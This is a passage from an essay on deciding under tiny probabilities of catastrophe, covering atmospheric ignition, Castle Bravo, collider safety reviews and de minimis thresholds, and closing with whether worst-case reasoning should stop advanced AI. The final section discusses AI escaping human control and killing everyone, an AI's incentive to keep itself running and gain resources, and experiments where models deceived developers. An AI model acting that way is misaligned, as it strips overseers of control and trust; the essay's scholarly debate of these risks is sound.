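AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes conflicting accounts of what Manhattan Project scientists concluded about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to an interview that Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Given the world's population at the time, a three-in-a-million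 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. But Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, insisted in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They assumed a pessimistic value for how readily nitrogen fuses where they lacked measurements. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so a fire could not sustain itself. But at the end of the report they acknowledged that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, and they called further work "highly desirable".

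The pessimistic value protected the physicists only against a mistake about a reaction they had included. Eight years later, Los Alamos went wrong by leaving a reaction out. On 1 March 1954 the laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands under the name Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. The designers had neglected its contribution, which turned out to be most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

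The designers of Castle Bravo were experts in a mature science and knew that a mistake could kill people. Bethe's confidence that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere proved justified, but an equally confident prediction of Castle Bravo's yield would have been wrong.

### What a one-in-a-billion estimate is worth

If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. As with the food additive, readers have to add the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens.

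In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe remains unlikely, again with a chance of one in 1,000. The calculation is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. Nearly all the danger comes from the possible flaw, so a more reassuring report would hardly reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. On the same assumptions, the chance of catastrophe would still be one in a million.

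A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if every biomedical journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but a long argument gives them more chances to make one.

The safety reviews of particle colliders contain such arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, critics feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strangelets. Reviewers answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One review used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each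 of the roughly 30 steps in its argument had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the reported limit.

The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described in 2005, five years after the collider began running. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After allowing for this, they calculated a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The episode confirms that experts can overlook a gap in an important safety argument, but it also shows that a flawed argument can reach the right conclusion.

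The worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create a black hole that threatened the Earth. A 2008 review gave several arguments against this. Well-supported theories predict that any black hole from the collider would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it could threaten the Earth only if it also lost its electric charge quickly, which physicists think unlikely. Even then, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The review's arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one of them alone.

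Ord and colleagues thought even this was not enough. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, its chance of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the review had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no basis for assuming so low a figure.

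There is no basis for assuming a higher probability either, and this is the main weakness of their method. A danger doesn't become likely because one argument against it fails. Strangelets would still have to exist, be stable, form in a collider and attract ordinary matter. Someone who put the chance of all four being true at one in a million would find both colliders acceptable. The calculation is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it doesn't provide better estimates.

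Ord and colleagues explain why their reasoning wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no mechanism connecting the two, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. This is Hansson's test of alternative causes. Critics of the colliders had proposed mechanisms, so their fears needed a proper answer.

Setting a probability cut-off also requires deciding how much risk is tolerable. The Brookhaven reviewers first described their limits as "a comfortable margin of error", then removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent calculated that another review's "safe and stringent" limit allowed 120 expected deaths over ten years. Nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people. According to AI Impacts, Kent proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year,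 or far less if future generations count. But if a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, reviewers can use it to establish Kent's limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below one in a trillion. They probably could not show that for any danger with a plausible mechanism.

### Unforeseeable, overlooked and dismissed

Some mistakes cannot be found by any inquiry possible at the time. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, and any filter that counted only foreseeable possibilities would have excluded radioactivity.

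The larger-than-expected yield of Castle Bravo could feasibly have been foreseen, although nobody foresaw it. The bomb's designers understood the general theory and knew that the fuel contained lithium-7. They could probably have learned more about its effect by measuring how lithium-7 behaved under bombardment with fast neutrons. A better rule for deciding which outcomes count would not have helped, because nobody had proposed this one. For such cases, Ord and colleagues recommend dividing a safety review between a team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and another that tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

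A second team would have had less to add at TEPCO, whose own engineers had done the calculation, or at Thiokol, whose engineers had warned about the *Challenger*'s seals. These engineers lacked the authority to make their companies take the danger into account. The remedy in such cases is a rule about who may dismiss an outcome and what reasons they must give. For example, the rule could require a company to get an outsider's agreement before dismissing an outcome.

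People can also count an outcome that turns out not to be a serious threat. In 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create deadly new pathogens. Biologists complied until a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, which allowed most of the research under strict guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The research proved mostly safe, and many of the guidelines were gradually relaxed. AI Impacts quotes the committee's chairman, the biochemist Paul Berg, as saying in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. The mistake delayed some research, but the biologists could correct it as they learned more.

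## Objections to ignoring remote or unforeseeable outcomes

The American biologists lost little by taking a remote danger seriously, and TEPCO lost three reactors after setting one aside. Cases like these might be a reason to drop the outcome filter and count everything, though a rule without a filter has drawbacks too, and they affect how strong the objections to filters seem.

### What happens without a filter

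In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for $100 and says that if she refuses, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people in another world. She thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), so refusing results in 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.001 expected deaths. If she values a life at $1 million, that is equivalent to losing $1,000, so handing over the $100 maximizes her expected utility. If she finds his story even less likely, he can increase the number of victims.

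A follower of maximin is even easier to rob. The stranger only has to threaten something worse than losing $100, however implausible the threat is. If the passer-by uses an outcome filter, she ignores the trillion deaths because she has no evidence that the stranger has magic powers, so she keeps her money.

The mugging relies on fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines this as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse, and that the same holds for good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it sounds, because doing so has serious drawbacks.

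In one thought experiment, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He keeps offering new swaps, each giving ten times as many years with a probability only 0.1 per cent lower than the last. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 of them, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

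A similar sequence for harms starts with a year of suffering that is certain to happen, and each step makes the suffering ten times longer and 0.1 per cent less likely. Each prospect seems worse than the one before. So if "worse than" is transitive, people should accept the certain year of suffering to avoid a practically non-existent chance of a vast amount of suffering.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to choose when there are tiny chances of enormous payoffs has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure payoff for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. Timid theories sometimes recommend refusing an increase in a payoff, however large, if accepting it would slightly lower the chance of getting the payoff. The remaining theories reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A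 is better than C.

Anyone who ignores chances below one in 10,000 is timid. They would accept the devil's first 9,205 swaps and refuse the next, even though the terms are the same. By then their ticket would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of working, so the cut-off would have protected them very little.

Timidity also conflicts with an argument about saving lives. Suppose a machine has a one in ten chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer can alter it to save 10,000, but in one of every hundred cases where it works, it will save only 999. This alteration is surely an improvement. After 1,000 alterations of this kind, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, even though every alteration improved it. Beckstead and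 Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible for many kinds of goods, and they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either.

A filter that requires evidence excludes the mugger's threat, which has none, but admits the devil's outcomes, whose probabilities are tiny but known. A worst-case rule then bases the decision only on the worst of those outcomes. Only a probability cut-off prevents this, and most of the objections below apply most strongly to cut-offs.

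### A jump at the edge

Suppose the government considering the crop laboratory ignores outcomes with a probability below 10 in 100,000. If biologists estimate the probability of the runaway organism at 9.9 in 100,000, the laboratory's worst outcome that counts is −30. If they revise the estimate to 10.1 in 100,000, it becomes −10,000, though the expected loss from the organism has risen only from 0.99 to 1.01.

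Peterson objected in 2002 that any line below which risks are ignored is arbitrary. He asked why people should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is 0.001 per cent higher. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) review his case against two proposals for a less arbitrary line. One is to ignore a risk no larger than the one nature already imposes. But natural risks can be serious, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground.

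The other proposal is to ignore harms that nobody could detect afterwards. Hansson replies with an example of three substances that each kill five in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a disease that nobody in the group would otherwise die of, so investigators can identify the five victims. With the second, ten people would have died of the disease anyway, so investigators can detect five extra deaths but can't tell which ones the substance caused. With the third, 100 would have died anyway, so the five extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. The proposal would ignore only the third substance, even though all three are equally deadly.

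Peterson concluded that the limit is vague, so that some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly not, with no sharp line between them. He assumed nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that whether such a risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In a population of 10²⁰, a one in a trillion risk would kill 100 million people.

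Critics also object that a rule that filters out remote outcomes is too sensitive to where the boundary lies and insensitive to all other differences in probability. Hopster replies that people need all their evidence to decide whether an outcome is a real possibility, so they aren't arbitrarily ignoring any of it. This is true of the decision to admit an outcome, but a worst-case test then gives that outcome the same influence whether its probability is 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

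A vague threshold doesn't remove the abrupt change in policy either, because officials still have to say yes or no. They can make the change smaller by matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence for the runaway organism might justify monitoring the laboratory, stronger evidence might justify sealed buildings, and only good evidence would justify a ban. Each step still has a threshold, but crossing it changes the response less. The objection therefore succeeds mainly against using a single threshold to decide between doing nothing and banning the project.

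### Small risks that add up

With the same cut-off of one in 10,000, suppose a regulator approves 10,000 independent activities, each with a 9 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or about 59 per cent, although no single application carried a risk that the regulator had to consider. The same sum applies to AI models released one after another.

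Lundgren and Stefánsson develop this into a dilemma about risks spread across many places. In a country with 1,000 towns of 10,000 people, a chemical might give each person a one in a million chance of dying. If the towns decide separately, each might ignore its chance of a death, which is about 1 per cent, even though the country should expect ten deaths and is almost certain to have at least one. But a regulator who judges the total risk must also consider the long run, including future chemicals that nobody can predict. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that thresholds for ignoring improbable outcomes have no place in rational decision-making.

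The regulator could set a limit on total risk and derive the cut-off for each activity from it. To keep the overall chance of disaster across 10,000 activities at 1 per cent, it would have to set each cut-off at about one in a million. It may not know how many applications will come, but even 20,000 at the original cut-off would raise the total to only about 2 per cent, and it can tighten the cut-off as they arrive. Somebody would also have to track the total across agencies, countries and decades, which is a harder problem.

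Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond to Aven and Seif, who defend such thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice. Requiring that people also know a good deal about a risk before they ignore it would help with the food additive, where the toxicologists distrusted their model. It doesn't help here, because 10,000 risks add up however well people understand them.

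Small chances of preventing harm add up too. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post on a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, applies this to human extinction. Each person's chance of preventing it may be small enough to ignore, but if everyone ignores their own chance, nobody will work to prevent it, even though their combined chance is too large to ignore.

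A threshold can also lead people to take a risk that they could avoid without giving anything up. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, a committee chooses paint for a playground. Two paints are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold and the committee ignores it completely, the paints count as equally good, though the safer one is plainly better.

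This objection can be answered by using the filter only to determine which outcomes can rule out an option. Outcomes that it excludes still count in the choice among the remaining options. Both paints pass the worst-case test, and the committee then chooses between them using everything it knows, including the tiny risk. Small risks need their ordinary small weight at this second stage. If they were used only to break ties, the committee would choose the riskier paint even if it were only a cent cheaper.

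The objection from adding up survives against any cut-off that officials apply to one activity at a time without keeping a running total.

### Dividing a disaster until it disappears

An outcome's probability depends on how narrowly people describe it. Suppose the runaway organism has a probability of 4 in 10,000, well above the cut-off. An analyst then splits this outcome into five variants, according to which crop dies first, and gives each a probability of 8 in 100,000. All five fall below the cut-off, so the analyst leaves the disaster out of the test.

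Dividing a risk into parts that each fall below the cut-off doesn't require bad faith. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of a house with a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a one in 20,000 chance for each of two types. If the owner may ignore any outcome less likely than one in 15,000, they have to consider asbestos but may ignore each type.

In an example from Pruss (2022), a lottery pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random from −1 up to some very large number. With 100,000 equally likely results, only one of which loses money, the lottery is clearly worth playing. But each result has a probability of one in 100,000, so a person who ignores outcomes less likely than one in 10,000 would have no outcomes left to consider.

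One repair is to ignore unlikely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cut-off, but Pruss points out that this doesn't settle which ones to ignore. The player could drop the smallest payments, including the loss, or the largest. Another repair, from the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to merge similar outcomes before applying the cut-off. Somebody then has to decide how similar they must be. If "an accident at the laboratory" includes both a ruined harvest and the end of all plant life, the group can count because a ruined harvest is probable enough, and the project is then judged by the end of plant life under a worst-case rule.

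Outcomes could instead count as the same when they are equally good or bad. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* warns that this may still treat too many outcomes as different, because every extra second of life could add a little value.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better repair, which they call tail discounting. They rank outcomes by value and look at the probability of getting a given outcome or anything more extreme. Only outcomes at the far ends of the ranking, where this combined probability is below the threshold, lose their ordinary weight. Suppose the five variants of the runaway organism differ in severity and nothing worse is on the list:

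| Loss | Probability | Probability of this loss or worse | Admitted at 10 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 40 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 9,500 | 8 in 100,000 | 32 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 10,500 | 8 in 100,000 | 16 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 11,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 | No |

The worst admitted loss is 10,500, so the disaster stays in the test. Splitting the disaster into 5,000 variants would change little, because the filter could remove at most the worst quarter of the scenario.

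The drawback is that the size of the losses in that last part makes no difference. The test would give the same result if the final row were 11 million instead of 11,000. This matters for human extinction. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, tail discounting probably wouldn't require people to ignore near-term extinction, even at a tiny probability, as long as both better and worse outcomes are likely enough. But someone who thinks hardly anything is worse than extinction can't rely on that condition. If the probability of extinction is also below the threshold, they would have to ignore it, even though worst-case rules are supposed to guard against it.

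Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal rather than improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus journey normally takes 20 minutes, a longer one is abnormal because it needs an explanation, such as a breakdown. An opponent's winning poker hand may be less likely than a breakdown, but it needs no special explanation. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones no longer removes it, because asbestos of one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as asbestos of the less abnormal type.

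However, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) show in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that the most abnormal outcomes can also be the most harmful. An extreme level of radon is both more abnormal and more dangerous than a moderate one, so Smith's rule could count the moderate level and ignore the extreme one. They also argue that an abnormal illness may be quite common, or cheap to treat.

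A filter based on evidence avoids both difficulties if people apply it to the general scenario. To include the runaway organism, they need reason to believe it could spread from plant to plant, not evidence about which crop would die first. Slicing is therefore a serious objection to cut-offs on single outcomes, but a much weaker one to filters that use combined probabilities or require a mechanism.

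### The reward for not looking

A filter that counts only known harms gives companies a financial reason not to look for others. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a new coating, and a $2 million study has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a danger that would keep the coating off the market. Skipping the study saves the company $7 million on average, which is the $2 million cost of the study plus 5 per cent of the $100 million.

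The condition of feasible foreseeability is meant to prevent this by counting any harm the company could have discovered. But nobody knows what the study would reveal until someone runs it, so the regulator can't say which harms were foreseeable. The condition therefore needs a duty to investigate, with a consequence for not doing so. If the company can't sell an untested coating, skipping the study costs it $100 million, compared with $7 million for running it.

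The duty to investigate has to be the same for everyone in a similar position. Otherwise a conscientious company that lists 20 possible hazards will face more restrictions than a careless rival that lists two. The *Wagon Mound* judgment suggests a suitable standard, because it depended on what a competent ship's engineer would have known. The duty also has to be limited, or opponents could demand a study of every disaster they can imagine. A reasonable version would cover the standard tests for that kind of product and any harm for which someone has proposed a credible mechanism. Occasionally the investigation is itself dangerous. For example, the most direct way to learn whether a virus could become airborne is to create an airborne strain.

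Another problem is that ambiguity aversion can make even free information unwelcome, as it did for the bettor who would pay not to hear whether the ball was yellow. Suppose a pesticide has a known 10 per cent chance of killing the bees in a valley. Permission is worth +10 if the bees survive and −50 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the regulator permits the pesticide.

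Now someone offers a free soil test, which is equally likely to come out positive or negative. The result is related to the danger to bees, but nobody knows whether a positive result means more danger or less. After either result, the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, so a regulator who uses the least favourable probability values permission at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 and refuses. Knowing this in advance, the regulator would give up as much as 4 to avoid the test.

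Someone who uses a single probability never has this problem, because at worst they can disregard the result. The ambiguity-averse regulator, like the bettor, could avoid it by committing in advance, in this case to permitting the pesticide whatever the test shows. That policy has an expected value of 4 under every probability in the set.

The example is a reason to distrust the decision rule rather than to avoid the test, since the bees are in the same danger whether or not anyone runs the test. It also suggests that the duty to investigate should be separate from the cautious rule officials use to make the final choice. If they derive the duty from that rule, they may conclude that they should not investigate.

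With such a duty in place, most of the objection from rewarded ignorance disappears. What remains is disagreement about how much investigation is enough.

### Surprises

No investigation finds every possible outcome, so a filter that counts only foreseeable ones can exclude the most important. Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons, for example, could have met every safety standard of the 1930s without learning that their products would damage the ozone layer. Stirling (2016) similarly objects that what its supporters call "science based" risk assessment represents uncertainty and ignorance poorly, because analysts assign a single probability to each item on a supposedly definitive list.

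Defenders of filters can reply that people can protect themselves against surprises without listing them, by leaving a margin of safety, preferring reversible actions, or acting in stages and watching what happens.

A safety margin protects against a familiar danger that turns out larger than expected. A safety zone designed for twice the highest forecast yield would have been large enough for Castle Bravo. But a margin only helps with dangers people have thought to measure. Setting the limit for breathing chlorofluorocarbons at a hundredth of the harmful dose would not have protected the ozone layer.

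Being able to reverse a decision protects against more kinds of surprise, but only if people notice the harm in time and stopping the activity also stops the damage. Countries could close the factories that made chlorofluorocarbons, but the gases already in the atmosphere remained there for decades.

Acting in stages limits the damage from a surprise and may reveal it early, but detecting rarer harms takes larger stages. If a harm occurred in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 trials without harm are fairly good evidence that its rate is below 1 per cent. Reaching the same confidence about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 trials. A two-year trial also can't reveal a disease that takes 20 years to develop, and a small trial may miss effects that appear only when the whole world uses a product.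 Hansson's altered earthworm is even harder to test in stages, because a small first release could become a full one if the worms bred and spread. Biologists would have to begin with sterile worms or a remote island.

These measures work best for harms that appear quickly, stay local and stop when the activity stops. The objection still applies to something new that spreads by itself and can't be recalled. People can take it into account by judging the action instead of its outcomes. For example, they could set a higher standard for an action that meets all of Hansson's criteria for serious cases, as the earthworm case does, even if nobody can name a specific disaster.

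That extra condition has to stay narrow, because refraining from an action can also have unforeseen outcomes. For instance, a country that rejects an unfamiliar vaccine technology may lack it when a new disease arrives. If novelty alone were enough to forbid an action, Manson's objection would apply again.

### Who judges what is plausible

Someone has to decide whether a mechanism is credible, whether five variants count as one scenario, and when an investigation has gone far enough. The people who know the most about a technology often work for the company that wants to sell it, and its opponents may have careers or competing products at stake.

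Even honest experts can give a biased answer if an interested party chooses among them. Suppose ten experts judge independently, and each is as likely to find a danger plausible as implausible. A company choosing its own expert fails to get a favourable opinion only if all ten find the danger plausible, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If one worried expert is enough for an outcome to count, the company's opponents succeed just as often.

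Interests affect the standard of evidence too. If a worse outcome needs less evidence, whoever decides how bad the outcome is also decides how much evidence is enough, as in the dispute over the Texas spider. A fixed standard would avoid such disputes, but Carter and Peterson think its supporters couldn't explain why catastrophes deserve special treatment.

Another objection draws on a comparison with ordinary knowledge. A sign saying that a bank opens on Saturdays may be good enough for someone with a routine errand, but not for someone who has to send money on Saturday to save a friend's life. When more is at stake, people need more evidence before they rely on a reassuring claim. For filters, this is a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss a severe outcome, once the other side has shown that the outcome is more than a mere possibility.

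A general threshold might give interested parties less room to influence which outcomes count. Wareham and Nardini proposed a way to find a probability that separates negligible risks from the rest. Holm examines their proposal in *Precaution, threshold risk and public deliberation* and thinks a sound method would be very important. Even if everyone accepted a threshold, interested parties could still dispute the probabilities or how to group the outcomes.

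Precaution and probabilistic assessment both require a judgement about which outcomes to leave out, and scientific evidence informs that judgement but doesn't settle it. An analyst who assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes has made the judgement in choosing the list. Yet critics often call precaution arbitrary and irrational, Stirling observes, and contrast it with assessments based on science.

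The objectors are therefore right that no filter is neutral, but dropping the filter wouldn't remove the problem, because whoever imagines the worst disaster would then control the decision. It would be better to choose the judges by a method neither side controls, have them apply the same standard to the dangers of acting and of not acting, and require them to publish their reasons. If the ten experts are evenly divided and officials pick one at random, the company's chance of a favourable opinion falls from 99.9 per cent to 50 per cent.

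## Should the worst case decide whether advanced AI is built?

Many of the people best placed to judge the dangers of advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and some of those companies' leaders have themselves warned of disaster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, as Häggström recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). In the same year Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, put the risk at between 10 and 25 per cent. One response is that nobody should build such systems, at least for now. Stated as a worst-case argument, it has four premises:

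1. There is a real possibility that advanced AI will escape human control and perhaps kill everyone.
2. Nobody has a reliable probability for this.
3. No benefit could make up for it.
4. The worst outcome of not building advanced AI is acceptable.

If all four are true, the case meets Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, and the cautious choice is not to build advanced AI. The argument is mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. It also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), the roughly human-level AI that might lead to superintelligence.

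### Is the danger a real possibility?

Häggström supports the first premise with three claims: machines could greatly exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, this could happen fairly soon, and such a machine may pursue other goals at our expense unless its developers make sure its goals match human values. The last claim rests partly on the theory that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. It also rests on experiments in which AI models misbehaved despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

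There is evidence for parts of the proposed mechanism for an AI catastrophe, which is more than anyone could offer for the runaway organism in the crop laboratory. People have also described the outcome in advance, so it passes a filter of scientific plausibility or feasible foreseeability. The evidence is still indirect, since a model that deceives its developers in an experiment is a long way from one that could defeat humanity. Amodei has objected that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), answers that anyone whose experience refutes the theory should explain where it fails. Amodei's objection is a good reason to doubt that disaster is inevitable, but the first premise requires only that it be a real possibility.

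In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. Price replied with a slogan, "big bang, low bar", for his rule that the threshold for paying attention to a danger should fall as the possible harm grows. He thinks people who want to set aside a threat to the species need to be much surer of their case than people who want to look into it, because wrongly dismissing the threat would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. He also saw no need to choose between present and future harms. But his rule covers only whether to pay attention to a danger, and a further argument is needed to show that people should stop building the technology.

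Some arguments set too low a threshold for which outcomes count. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, starting from general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". But a non-zero risk can be a mere possibility. A 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues offers better support for their argument. Over a third of the AI researchers surveyed thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

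### Numbers that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for the second premise, although they oppose the conclusion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. A second way is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement,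 which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting spent months trying to persuade one another about this chance. The AI experts' median estimate was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds.

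A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimate of a very unlikely catastrophe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times too high. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

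Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A defender of the worst-case argument can accept all their criticisms of the estimates, because the argument doesn't use any. The defender can also point out that reasonable people reject the belief that superintelligence would be safe. The unreliability of the estimates therefore means only that both sides need a case that doesn't depend on them, and it doesn't settle whether to build advanced AI.

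### A taxi at a drawbridge

Häggström defends restraint with a story about a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver suggests jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver because the probability of disaster is unknown, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and, unlike the driver, he does not ask the people he puts at risk.

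Häggström also finds a precedent for releasing a system amid such doubts. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that researchers needed to do more work to understand the risk. He compares this with the end of the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, which also called for more work after a reassuring conclusion.

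The third premise looks obvious in the taxi example because the passengers give up so little by waiting. Häggström accepts that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the possible harm is still many orders of magnitude greater. It is harder to say how much risk a very large benefit could justify.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2 per cent. He argued that this much risk is worth taking for the hope that AI will save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

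He warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. Aaronson's limit was for AI development as a whole, so an even split over 35 releases would allow only about 0.06 per cent for each. However, the risks may not be independent. If they all came from one possible shared flaw that would take effect at the first release, surviving that release would rule out the flaw in the rest, and the total would stay at 2 per cent. The total could also be much higher than an even split suggests, because later models are likely to be more capable.

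Price's limit of one in 10 million, taken from commercial aviation, is 200,000 times stricter than Aaronson's. Even so, it would allow 800 expected deaths, far more than the expected deaths from one flight. It isn't clear whether the AI equivalent of a single flight would be a release, a year of use or the whole technology.

### Bostrom's patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, surprised many readers by arguing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a high risk could be worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure.

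His simplest model counts only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

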